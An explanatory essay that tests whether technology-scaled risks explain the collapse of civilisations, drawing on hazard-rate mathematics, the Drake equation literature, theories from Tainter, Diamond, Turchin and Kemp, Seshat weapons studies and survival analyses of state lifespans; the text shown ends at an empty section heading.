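# Risks That Grow with Technology as an Explanation of Civilisational Collapse

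## What does the claim say, and what would it explain?

Technology-scaled risk is a risk of collapse or extinction that becomes more likely or more severe as a civilisation's technical capabilities grow. An army with bronze weapons can burn a city, while two states with hydrogen bombs can burn most of the world's large cities in an afternoon. Some astronomers, physicists and philosophers have concluded from such comparisons that the more a civilisation can do, the more easily it can destroy itself, and that this is why civilisations fail to last.

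Proponents apply the claim to past societies, many of which have fallen; to the present global civilisation, which has not failed and may never do so; and to the galaxy, where astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. These applications are easily confused. The astronomers Westby and Conselice hold that any civilisation able to send messages over large distances probably also has the means to destroy itself. Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence* takes up their argument and, within a few lines, likens the vanished senders of radio signals to the Maya and the Mycenaeans and draws a warning for Earth. But several million people speak Mayan languages today. If civilisations elsewhere ended as the Maya cities did, their planets would still have inhabitants, some of whom might build radio telescopes again. Why the Maya cities emptied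 and whether a nuclear war could kill everyone are separate questions, and answering either would still leave largely unexplained why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

### Collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

Collapse here means a rapid and lasting loss of a society's political order, population or economic complexity. People usually survive it. Extinction means that no human beings remain. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Some writers count a global collapse of civilisation as existential in itself, but this definition rules out recovery by the survivors, which ought to remain an open question.

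The western Roman Empire shows that collapse can fall far short of extinction. In 395, emperors still governed the territory from Britain to North Africa. By 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus in Italy, Gothic, Vandal, Frankish and other kings ruled most of it. The population of the city of Rome fell from several hundred thousand around 400 to some tens of thousands by the later sixth century. In Britain, coins went out of use, and potters stopped using the wheel for generations. Some historians prefer to call this a transformation, which describes the changes in religion and law well enough, but the western state did end, along with much of its economy.

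The people of the western Roman Empire survived its fall. They went on ploughing, smelting iron and grinding grain in watermills. Their Latin turned into French, Spanish and Italian, and in many places they lived under versions of Roman law. The eastern half of the empire, with the same technology, outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted even a worldwide "dark ages" among the disasters humanity can endure, provided that it passes. So an explanation of Rome's fall has to account for the loss of a state and an economy, while an explanation of human extinction also has to account for the death of every farmer, including those who never depended on the state.

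### How risk adds up

The claim is about how long things last, and the natural measure for that is the hazard rate: the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Summed over time, the hazard rate gives the cumulative risk. If H(t) stands for the cumulative risk up to year t, the probability of surviving to year t is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk after 1,000 years is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%. After 10,000 years the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as time goes on. A civilisation has a chance of surviving forever only if its cumulative risk stays finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough. If the rate is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves with each century after that, the centuries add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to the cumulative risk. The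 total never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving forever is about 82%.

A constant hazard, whether from volcanoes, epidemics or bad emperors, eventually ends every civilisation. The fact that no civilisation has lasted for ever is therefore not evidence for the claim, because it would be expected even if technology had nothing to do with collapse. The claim is that the hazard rate, or the size of the disaster when it comes, rises with technical ability, and only evidence about that rise can support it.

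Technology can add to the hazard in two ways. A state risk lasts as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology, and it accumulates over that time. For example, each year that the United States and Russia keep their nuclear missiles ready adds another year's chance of war by accident or by decision. A transition risk comes once, when people develop or introduce a new technology. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of those involved worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, a risk that ended with the test.

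The difference between state and transition risks affects what a civilisation should do. Moving quickly helps against a state risk if a safer state lies ahead, but a transition risk calls for care, and haste brings no benefit. In practice the distinction can blur. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, the radio astronomer von Hoerner (1973) observed that weapon systems go out of date about every seven years, and that each replacement may upset the balance between the great powers. He calculated that if each changeover carries a 10% chance of war, war becomes more likely than peace after 46 years. Each changeover is a transition risk, but an arms race that never stops keeps repeating it, so the combined risk behaves like a state risk, here with a hazard rate of about 1.5% a year.

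Von Hoerner offered the 10% as an illustration and had no data behind it. The great powers have since gone 53 years without a war of the kind he feared, but on his own assumption the chance of that was about 45%, so the peace is only weak evidence that his figure was too high.

### How the idea arose

For most of history nobody could have put the claim in this form, because the idea of human extinction by natural means hardly existed. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give several reasons. Until Georges Cuvier showed that certain giant bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons, most naturalists doubted that any species could die out. Before Darwin, scholars widely believed that humans stood apart from the rest of nature. Religious accounts of the end of the world nearly always left survivors, on Earth or in an afterlife. And until the second half of the twentieth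 century, the only way scientists agreed humanity might die out was the slow running-down of the universe. Novelists had imagined other ways before then. A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* expects an enormous boiler to blow up the Earth, and H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in 1914.

Nuclear weapons turned a fanciful idea into a scientific concern. In 1945 veterans of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock shows how close its editors think the world is to destruction. They set it at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and at two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons. In 1991 they moved it back to seventeen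 minutes because the Cold War had ended, although the superpowers could still build the bombs. So even people whose job was to warn judged that danger depended on more than technical ability.

Astronomers turned this worry into a general law of civilisations. Anyone planning to listen for radio signals from other stars needs to know how many civilisations are sending them. The Drake equation estimates this number, and its last term, L, is the average time for which a civilisation can be detected. In a 1961 article in *Science*, von Hoerner put the average duration at about 6,500 years. He thought that the struggle for domination and the wish for an easy life had driven technical progress on Earth, and that the first leads to destruction and the second to degeneration. His list of possible endings ran from the death of all life on a planet to a loss of interest in science. The last of these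 would shorten L without necessarily involving collapse, because a civilisation that stops building transmitters may otherwise be thriving.

Carl Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, found von Hoerner's estimates very pessimistic, though he too saw a "sober possibility" that L for Earth would be a matter of decades. He imagined two extremes, in which a civilisation either destroys itself within a century of becoming able to communicate or learns to live with itself and lasts more than a hundred million years. He reasoned that a civilisation that gets through the first century is unlikely to destroy itself later. Sagan guessed that at least a few per cent get through, and so took ten million years as the average. This average is misleading as a forecast for any particular civilisation, because if a few per cent last more than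 a hundred million years, L is in the millions of years even when well over nine in ten civilisations die within a century.

Shklovskii and Sagan (1966), in *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, brought the question of how long civilisations last to a general readership. Platt (1965), an American biophysicist, had published a milder view the year before. He described the upheaval of his time as "a unique transitional crisis, like adolescence", and wondered whether countries such as the United States were already past the worst of it. Platt thought of the danger mainly as a transition risk, while von Hoerner's arms race is closer to a state risk. Much of the later argument depends on which view is more accurate.

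Von Hoerner later widened the list of dangers in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), arguing that overpopulation, self-destruction and genetic decline arise so naturally that emerging civilisations in general should expect all three. For population, he fitted a curve to two thousand years of data, found no sign of levelling off up to 1970, and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. He did not take the infinity literally, but he did expect drastic change, forced by great effort or great suffering. In 2026 the world has a little over eight billion people, and the population grows by less than 1% a year, compared with 2% in his day. Birth rates fell, in most countries without the regimentation he thought necessary. The trend had held for twenty centuries but turned within a few years of his writing, which is a reason to hesitate before extending any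 such trend from one planet to all.

The philosophical version came later, in 2002, when Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He held that, apart from the impact of a large comet or asteroid, there were probably no significant risks of this kind before the middle of the twentieth century. He counted the atomic test of 1945 as the first that humans made, and the build-up of nuclear arsenals as a much greater one. If he is right, the technology-scaled risk of extinction is about eighty years old, and no earlier society can have collapsed because of it. His argument does not address whether older societies faced smaller technology-scaled risks that could ruin only a single kingdom.

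Bostrom counts the burning of the atmosphere as an existential risk, although it later proved physically impossible, because people at the time could not be sure. This is the right way to count risks when deciding whether to go ahead with a nuclear test, but not when explaining why civilisations disappear, since an impossible event cannot have destroyed any of them.

### What an explanation has to show

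A good reason to worry about a technology is therefore not necessarily a good explanation of a collapse. The explanation has to meet four conditions.

The mechanism must have existed. For a past society, this means identifying something its people could do at the time that could have brought the society down. For the present civilisation, physics and biology can settle much of the question in advance. For the rest of the galaxy, there is nothing to inspect, so any mechanism has to be inferred from Earth. Earth's own technical civilisation has not yet ended, so there is not even one known example to draw on, as Sagan remarked of L, the lifetime of a technical civilisation.

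The claim also requires that risk grew with technology, so that more capable societies ran a higher risk than less capable ones, or the same society ran a higher risk as its abilities grew. Showing that a society used a dangerous technique and later fell is not enough. Technology also lowers some hazards (a civilisation with rockets may be able to deflect an asteroid, and one with granaries can get through a bad harvest), so the total risk must rise if the claim is to explain why civilisations fail to last.

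How strong the mechanism must be depends heavily on what it is meant to explain. A 10% chance of extinction this century would be alarming, but it would explain almost nothing about the silence of the galaxy. Sagan's figures imply that a new technical civilisation arises in the galaxy about once every ten years. If a civilisation that survives lasts a hundred million years, ten million others arise during its lifetime. For the galaxy to hold fewer than one long-lived civilisation on average, fewer than one in ten million could survive. Sagan optimistically treated the origin of life as practically certain on a suitable planet. If life is much rarer than that, a smaller share of civilisations would need to destroy themselves, but the rarity of life would then explain most of the silence.

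For the claim to be a good explanation, rival causes must not account for the same facts equally well. Drought, epidemics, invasion and civil war have all ruined societies without any help from dangerous inventions. Universe Today's *How Long Do Civilisations Last?* describes a calculation by the physicists Sohrab Rahvar and Shahin Rouhani that uses the galaxy's silence, the lack of any sign of other civilisations, to set an upper limit on how long advanced civilisations last. Even a firm limit would not show what ended them, and the silence may equally mean that hardly any ever existed. Von Hoerner himself did not think that self-destruction was the main reason for the silence. In 1973 he allowed that many civilisations may end in their crises, but he guessed that the survivors settle down and turn to other interests, and that this is why astronomers see no sign of them.

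## Did dangerous technology bring down past societies?

Most scholars who have proposed a general theory of collapse blame rising costs, damaged land, feuding elites or inequality rather than dangerous technology. In their accounts, technology made these troubles possible or delayed them. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, divide such theories into those based on causes outside a society, such as war or environmental disaster, and those based on causes within it. They add that an outside shock is never the whole explanation, because something within the society had already made it vulnerable.

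### Costs, land, elites and inequality

The American archaeologist Joseph Tainter set out the best-known theory of collapse from internal causes in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that a society responds to problems, such as a hostile neighbour or a run of bad harvests, by adding garrisons, granaries or layers of officials, all of which take food and labour to maintain. People tend to try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later additions take more resources and achieve less, until further additions only keep things as they were. By then the society has few reserves for the next emergency, and its taxpayers get so little in return that breaking away, or letting invaders in, begins to look attractive. Tainter saw collapse as a way of economising, in which people drop a level of organisation that no longer justifies the resources it uses.

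His main example is Rome. The early conquests paid for themselves, and after the army captured the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC the state stopped taxing its citizens in Italy. Once no rich neighbours remained within reach, the emperors had to fund the empire's defence from each year's harvest. They put less and less silver into the coins, until by about AD 270 there was hardly any. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them, and some farmers abandoned their land.

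In this theory, invention is itself an investment with diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries come first, but a new source of energy can postpone collapse. The inventions don't have to be dangerous, and a society with only ox-carts and tax registers could go through every step. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of the returns on complexity, and it is easy to find diminishing returns in a society already known to have fallen.

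Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) comes closer to the technology claim, because in his cases people do the damage with their own tools. Diamond, a geographer, lists five factors in collapse: environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners, and how a society responds to its problems. He argues that the settlers of Easter Island cut down the palm forest, lost much of their soil and the timber for their canoes, and suffered famine and war before any European arrived.

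Archaeologists and historians re-examined Diamond's cases in *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee. They generally objected that he mistakes change for failure, when most of the peoples he describes moved, reorganised and left descendants. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued that rats caused much of the deforestation on Easter Island by arriving with the settlers and eating the palm nuts, and that the population crashed only after Europeans brought disease and slave raids. A team led by Víctor Moreno-Mayar sequenced the genomes of fifteen islanders for *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) and found no sign of an earlier crash. The forest disappeared on either account, but it is now doubtful whether its loss destroyed the islanders' society, as the claim requires.

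Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist and now looks for regularities in history, traces collapse to competition within the elite. In good times the population grows, so wages fall and rents rise. Landowners prosper and have more heirs, and rich commoners try to join them, but the number of good positions at court and in the army does not keep pace. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. The disappointed candidates gather around rival leaders. The state spends more to keep the elites content and collects less from an impoverished peasantry, and when its money runs out it can no longer prevent a civil war. Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov traced this cycle through England, France, Russia and Rome in *Secular Cycles* (2009). Better farming may lengthen the growth phase, but a society can complete the cycle without any new inventions.

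Of these writers, Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher, gives weapons the largest role. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he replaces "civilisation" with "Goliath", meaning a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. According to Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of one of his talks, three conditions let such societies form: crops that a raider or tax collector can see, store and steal; weapons that a small group can monopolise; and land that people cannot easily leave. According to The Tyee's (2025) review of the book, these weapons were first made of bronze and then of iron. Those who hold power then gain more of it. Kemp told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that settlements start out fairly equal, grow more hierarchical, and often become unstable once inequality is high.

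Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, is one of his opening examples. Maize reached the area around 900, and by about 1050 some 10,000 to 15,000 people lived there among earthen pyramids. A priestly class that practised human sacrifice ruled them. One grave holds 53 women, nearly all under 26. Within decades the inhabitants were building a palisade and leaving. The population halved in fifty years, and a little over a century later the city and a large region around it were empty.

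Maize gave the priests something to collect, so in a sense a new technology led to Cahokia's fall, but only by making the city possible. Anything that brings a city into being is a cause of its end in that weak sense, and the claim that dangerous technology brought down past societies needs a stronger link. Inequality alone is not a sufficient explanation either, because nearly all states were unequal, including some that lasted a thousand years. It cannot explain why one state fell in a particular century while its neighbour did not. Iron poses another difficulty, because cheaper weapons are harder for a few people to keep to themselves. Iron ore is far more common than the copper and tin that go into bronze, and *The horse bit and bridle kicked off ancient empires*, which Turchin wrote with a historian, credits iron-working with making weapons and armour cheaper.

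Kemp also gives a reason to think that written records exaggerate how bad collapses were. Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt around the end of the Old Kingdom, claimed in his tomb inscription that all of Upper Egypt was starving and people were eating their children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and more conflict, but little evidence of mass death. They have also found that ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. The people who could write had the most to lose when a court fell, and peasants who moved from a city to the land left almost no trace for archaeologists to find. Some famous collapses may therefore have been much less destructive than the texts suggest, which leaves less destruction that dangerous technology could explain.

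### The progress trap

In *A Short History of Progress* (2004), the Canadian writer Ronald Wright made the strongest case that technology itself ruined past societies. He wrote that hunters made progress when they learned to kill two mammoths instead of one, but made too much when they learned to drive a whole herd over a cliff, because they ate well for a while and then had nothing to hunt. This is an example of a progress trap, a technique that works well on a small scale and that people come to depend on, but that is ruinous on a large scale. By the time the damage shows, the population is too large to feed by the old methods. Wright extended the idea to weapons, up to the hydrogen bomb. Unlike the mechanisms Tainter and Turchin proposed, the progress trap is fully a risk that grows with technology.

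One of his main examples is irrigation in Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia (now Iraq). River water carries a little dissolved salt. On a badly drained plain, irrigation water soaks down and raises the water table. When salty groundwater gets close enough to the surface, it rises through the soil and evaporates, leaving its salt among the roots. As farmers build more canals, they bring in more water and, over time, more salt.

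Thorkild Jacobsen, a scholar of Sumerian texts, and the archaeologist Robert Adams put this forward as a cause of Sumer's decline in *Salt and Silt in Ancient Mesopotamian Agriculture* (1958). They traced the trouble to a canal from the Tigris that a ruler of the city of Girsu dug around 2400 BC, after a long quarrel over water with a city upstream. Part of their evidence was a change of crop. Farmers had grown about as much wheat as barley in 3500 BC, but barley stands salt better, and by 2100 BC wheat made up less than 2% of the crop around Girsu. By 1700 BC it had disappeared from the south. Temple and palace records also pointed to falling yields:

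| Date | Yield (litres per hectare) | Change since 2400 BC |
|---|---|---|
| about 2400 BC | 2,537 | – |
| about 2100 BC | 1,460 | −42% |
| about 1700 BC | 897 | −65% |

Jacobsen and Adams were sure that salt played an important part in the end of Sumerian civilisation, but they did not think any single cause could explain it.

Marvin Powell, another specialist in the texts, disputed this in 1985. He argued that the scribes' figures do not show a steady fall in yields and that Sumerian farmers knew how to control salt. Farmers may also have shifted to barley for other reasons, since it ripens earlier than wheat and needs less water. Michal Artzy and Daniel Hillel defended the older view in 1988, arguing from soil science that farmers can wash salt out of a field only if the water can drain away, and that this plain had almost no drainage. Scholars agree that irrigation can salt these soils,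 as it does in Iraq today, but they dispute how bad the damage was in antiquity and when it happened.

If Jacobsen and Adams were right about every figure, yields fell by about 0.15% a year for seven centuries, too slowly for most farmers to notice in a lifetime. Partway through the decline, when yields were already far below their old level, the kings of Ur built one of the most closely administered states of the ancient world. It fell around 2004 BC to an army from Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, after years of raids by Amorite tribes and a grain shortage in the capital. Salt and drought may each have made the shortage worse. Power later moved up the plain to Babylon, where scribes went on copying Sumerian literature for more than a thousand years. Over two thousand years after the fall of Ur, the Sasanian kings of Persia ruled the plain and dug larger canals there than anyone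 before them.

The progress trap passes the first test of an explanation, because the mechanism existed, and probably the second, because the danger grew with the canals. But it is a weak explanation compared with rival causes. It also does not scale up as Wright wants, because salt could impoverish the farmers who overwatered their fields but not farmers in Egypt or on the Indus.

### Iron, horses and empires

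Weapons are a better candidate, since people make them to destroy. Turchin and many colleagues have studied them using Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies in a form computers can compare.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, asked what drove the spread of military technology before the Industrial Revolution. For 373 societies in 35 regions, they recorded which of 46 techniques each used, from metals, bows and armour to war animals and fortifications, and combined these into one score per region per century. They then tried to predict the score from conditions a hundred years earlier, so that the supposed cause always came before the effect. Apart from the earlier score, the best predictors were the size of the world's population, closeness to the Silk Routes, the presence of iron and cavalry, and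 sharing a language family with well-armed societies. Farm yields had a weaker effect. The size and sophistication of the state had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers.

This result challenges the idea that a civilisation's own abilities endanger it. The network of trade and rivalry around a society mostly determined how well armed it was. Stateless herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, and the farming empires to their south had to respond. A state that did not adopt cavalry would still have faced attackers who had it.

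In a second study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues asked instead what made societies large and complex. They measured each society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), its levels of hierarchy and the sophistication of its government, and tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes. A combined score for iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three measures. Military technology in general, farm yields and the time since people took up farming also helped predict them. Trade, money, irrigation, religion and class divisions added little or nothing. In the equation for scale, the arrival of both iron and cavalry roughly doubles a society's scale in the first century (an increase of 0.32 on a base-10 logarithmic measure), after which growth slows and levels off.

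Over the long run, the largest states grew as weapons improved. The first states larger than 100,000 square kilometres appeared after bronze weapons spread, and Egypt passed one million after war chariots came into use. Empires arose in each of the main regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry reached it, and the largest exceeded three million. The European colonial empires followed gunpowder by a similar interval. If better weapons had made large societies less and less viable, the largest states should have shrunk instead.

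Individual states fared much worse. The new weapons of the first millennium BC made war far deadlier, and Turchin notes in his article on the horse bit that war destroyed many societies while a few, such as Persia, Rome and Han China, grew enormous. Often the states that grew did so by absorbing the ones that fell. When Captain Cook reached Hawaii in 1778, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands. Soon afterwards one ruler, Kamehameha, obtained Western arms and brought them all into one kingdom, ending his rivals' independence. In *Can math explain history*, Turchin argues that this kind of destruction spreads bureaucracies and other costly institutions, because societies that have them destroy those that do not.

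Iron and cavalry helped conquerors destroy states and build larger ones. A conquered state has not usually collapsed in the sense that matters here, because the victor takes over the fields, the taxpayers and often the officials, and the region may end up more organised than before. Better weapons can therefore raise the hazard rate for every state in a region without raising the risk that the region loses its cities and government.

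The best case for weapons as a cause of true collapse is the end of the Bronze Age. Around 1200 BC, the palace states of Greece, the Hittite empire in Anatolia and many cities of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few generations. The historian Robert Drews argued in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) that foot soldiers with javelins and a new type of sword had learned to defeat the chariots these kingdoms relied on. If he was right, a military innovation destroyed a system of states, and nothing of comparable size replaced it for centuries. Other scholars give more weight to drought, earthquakes, revolt and the breakdown of trade. Iron and cavalry came too late to be the cause, since Turchin and colleagues date their joint arrival to about 1000 BC.

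The Seshat results are limited evidence about collapse. Turchin and colleagues measured how large and complex societies were, not how often they collapsed. Their data come at intervals of a century, so they can miss a state that rose and fell in between. Predicting later size from earlier weapons is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but a hidden cause may still explain both. Simulations do support the results. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) reported that their model explained only 16% of the variation in the record when they left out the spread of military technology. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) also had to include particular regional advances in warfare and farming before his simulated states followed the real pattern.

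Few historians have examined any of this. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel (2026) looked up recent citations of Turchin's books and found almost none by historians. He regrets this because he thinks the approach is promising, but he notes that it fits the Incas badly, since they built a huge empire without horses or iron. Turchin and colleagues point to the Incas' use of llamas for transport, but Scheidel reasonably doubts that this explains very much.

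### Local collapses and a global one

According to Kemp's figures, Rome and Han China at their height each ruled 60 to 70 million people on five or six million square kilometres, about 4% of the world's land. Neither could have destroyed the other, and neither knew that the Americas existed. No ancient government could have brought down all the others, even with every weapon it had.

Surviving societies also kept what the fallen society knew. British potters stopped using the wheel after the Romans left, but potters on the continent kept using it, and it eventually returned to Britain. In their study of military technology, Turchin and colleagues find that distant regions increasingly had the same sets of techniques from about 2500 BC. When a region lost a technique for a time, others usually already had it.

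For these reasons, the list of fallen states is poor evidence for or against the claim that technology will destroy the present civilisation. Humanity has survived every collapse so far, but no society on the list had the means to cause a worldwide one, so this record doesn't show whether humanity would survive that. Past collapses can teach us something about how collapses start, but very little about how one would spread across the world.

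Kemp thinks the past is a better guide than this suggests. He argues that the psychology that drove people to war has not changed, and that the modern world has more of what earlier Goliaths had: more energy, more people in cities, and states almost everywhere. He criticises Diamond's choice of cases, four of which were small, isolated communities, and prefers the Late Bronze Age, when several kingdoms and empires depended on one another for trade.

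But the changes Kemp lists also weaken the comparison with past societies. In the Roman Empire, about nine people in ten were farmers. Today more than half of humanity lives in cities, and wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. People who left Cahokia could walk beyond the reach of its rulers, whereas states now claim almost all habitable land. A few states also have nuclear weapons, which can do damage across continents, and industry can alter the climate of the whole planet. Kemp therefore thinks future collapses would be much grimmer than past ones. Because his conclusion rests on what has changed since those earlier collapses, they cannot confirm it.

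In 1988 Tainter went further, arguing that a single country can no longer collapse because its neighbours would either absorb it or prop it up, so the next collapse would have to be global. Somalia fits this argument poorly. Its central government fell in 1991, no neighbour annexed the country, and for years no outside power restored the state. Kemp reports that a decade later infant mortality and extreme poverty were lower than under the dictatorship. So a state can still collapse alone, and its people can survive the collapse, at least while the rest of the world keeps trading with them.

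## How long have states and the human species lasted?

To find out whether the hazard rate rises, researchers need the start and end dates of many states, including uneventful ones. A list of famous collapses cannot show this because it leaves out the years in which nothing happened. Researchers apply survival analysis to the dates, the same method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis.

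The method takes all the states that reached a given age, say 100 years, and counts how many ended soon afterwards. This gives the hazard rate at that age, and the rates for all ages form a curve that may rise, fall or stay flat.

A flat curve means that a state's risk of ending doesn't depend on its age. A state that has lasted 300 years has the same chance of lasting another 50 as a new one, and lifespans follow an exponential distribution, with many short lives and a few very long ones. Haywood found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors fit this pattern, ending at a constant rate from 221 BC to 1911, with a half-life of ten years. If states behave the same way, they probably fall to shocks that strike old and young alike, such as invasions and droughts. Competition could also keep the risk constant, if a state's rivals improve as fast as it does.

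A risk of collapse that rises with a state's age suggests that something harmful builds up inside it, such as debt, salt in the soil or a surplus of ambitious nobles. A falling risk suggests that institutions grow stronger with practice. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, describes the writer Nassim Taleb's view that human ventures, including civilisations, "age" in reverse in this way.

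But the average hazard rate can also fall with age when no state becomes safer. Suppose half of all new states have a hazard rate of 1% a year and the other half 0.1%, and neither rate ever changes. The average starts at 0.55%. After 300 years about 95% of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.16%. The early loss of fragile states can also hide ageing, so a flat curve for a mixed group does not prove that each state stays equally robust.

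### Do states age?

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found no sign that empires became more likely to end as they aged. He used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans fit an exponential curve with an average of about 220 years, which means that an empire of any age had a roughly 0.45% chance of ending in a given year.

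Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated Arbesman's analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years and reached the same conclusion. The average lifespan was 298 years. An exponential distribution with that average would have a standard deviation of 298 years and a median of 207 years, and the observed values were 310 and 210. A formal test showed no significant departure from an exponential distribution (p = 0.71), though, as Ciliberti notes, this does not prove that the lifespans follow one.

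Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead, in *The vulnerability of aging states*, that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. They used the Seshat database, with 291 entries, and took 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from a second database, MOROS (short for "mortality of states"). Kemp, who worked on the study, explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often end in quarrels over the succession. States still age much less than people, whose risk of dying, according to Washington State University, doubles every six or seven years.

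Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* reports a stronger form of ageing among civilisations between 3000 BC and AD 1000. Few civilisations in its data ended early and most ended late, just as most people die in old age.

Part of the disagreement comes from sample size, since 41 lifespans are too few to reveal a moderate rise. Another part comes from which states are on the list, since a few very old ones can change the result. Ciliberti's two longest-lived entries, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, each lasted around 2,000 years. Without them the average falls to 277 years and the standard deviation to about 250. A rising hazard would produce a standard deviation below the average, although a gap of this size could easily be chance. Elam is one of 30 entries that *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) left out because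 their dates or their status as states were too uncertain.

The rise that Scheffer and colleagues found could also come from gaps in the record. A kingdom that fell after twenty years left fewer inscriptions and ruins than one that lasted two hundred, so historians are more likely to have missed it. If 1,000 states all faced a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, about 221 would fall in the first 50 years and 172 in the next 50. If historians missed half of the first group, the risk would appear to rise from 12% in the first 50 years to 22% in the next 50, even though it was constant. However, gaps could produce a rise lasting two centuries only if historians had also missed many states that survived for well over a hundred years, and these are harder to overlook.

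The agreement between the two databases is weaker support than it looks, because Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources for MOROS. Archaeology provides better support. The Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, about two centuries apart on average. Before these crises, their population took longer to recover from droughts and other shocks, as did the first farmers of Europe. Slower recovery is a more direct sign of growing fragility than a list of dates. Premodern states probably became more fragile in their first two centuries, though by how much is uncertain.

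### Age, complexity and technology

None of this gives a hazard rate for collapse, because the historians whose dates Kemp collected often mark the end of a state by a change of rulers. A Chinese general overthrowing a dynasty but keeping its officials counts as an ending, and so does the collapse of Mycenaean Greece, where people lost their government, their writing and much of their population. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that describes the dataset, warns users that many entries did not end in collapse. Some of the best-known collapses are also missing, because the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Easter Island are among the 30 exclusions.

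A state's age is also distinct from its complexity and its technology. Late in Egypt's Old Kingdom, the state was centuries old and had an elaborate bureaucracy, but its craftsmen worked mostly with copper and stone tools. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has a weak administration, but its people use mobile phones and its soldiers carry automatic rifles. In many states all three increase together, so a hazard that rises with age could easily be mistaken for one that rises with technology.

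Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, try to measure the burden of complexity. They fit one equation to the territory of fourteen empires:

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt)).

Here x is the empire's territory, r the rate at which it would otherwise expand, and t the time in years before or after its peak. The exponential term stands for the cost of administration. The empire grows until this cost outweighs the expansion, and then it shrinks. In the best fit for Britain, the cost grows by about 7% a year. The Colonial Service grew at a similar pace, from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

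The equation describes the shape of many empires' histories, but it is weak evidence about causes. The burden in it grows with time alone, regardless of the empire's size or number of officials, so it cannot distinguish complexity from age. Roman and colleagues compared it with an outside measure in only three cases. They also smoothed out some sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, even though Brazil did break away from Portugal in 1822.

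None of these studies tests the effect of technology directly. Ciliberti comes closest, because he compared empires from before and after AD 500 and found that they grew and shrank in much the same way. Arbesman's data stop at AD 600, while Ciliberti's include many later empires with better weapons. If better weapons shortened the lives of empires, we would expect Ciliberti's average lifespan to be shorter than Arbesman's, but it is longer. This is only weak evidence, because the two lists count empires by different rules (Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire).

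In an essay excerpted in *The Lives of Empires* on the blog Isegoria, the British general John Glubb argued that immense changes in transport and warfare had not altered how long empires last. But he got his regular lifespans of about 250 years by choosing convenient dates. He dated the end of the Roman Empire to AD 180, almost three centuries before its western half fell.

A proper test would compare states of similar age and size but different technology to see which ended sooner. Seshat has much of the data needed. But if the data stopped at 1800, as in the study by Scheffer and colleagues, the test would provide little evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

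Scheffer nonetheless argues, in a statement from the University of Exeter, that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to what brought down earlier states. He mentions a sense of unfairness, and scarcity that climatic extremes make worse. Both may well weaken a modern state, but neither requires dangerous inventions. The United States, for example, is 250 years old, which would put it past the steep part of the curve with or without nuclear weapons. The global civilisation has no founding date, and its member states differ widely in age.

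### The track record of the species

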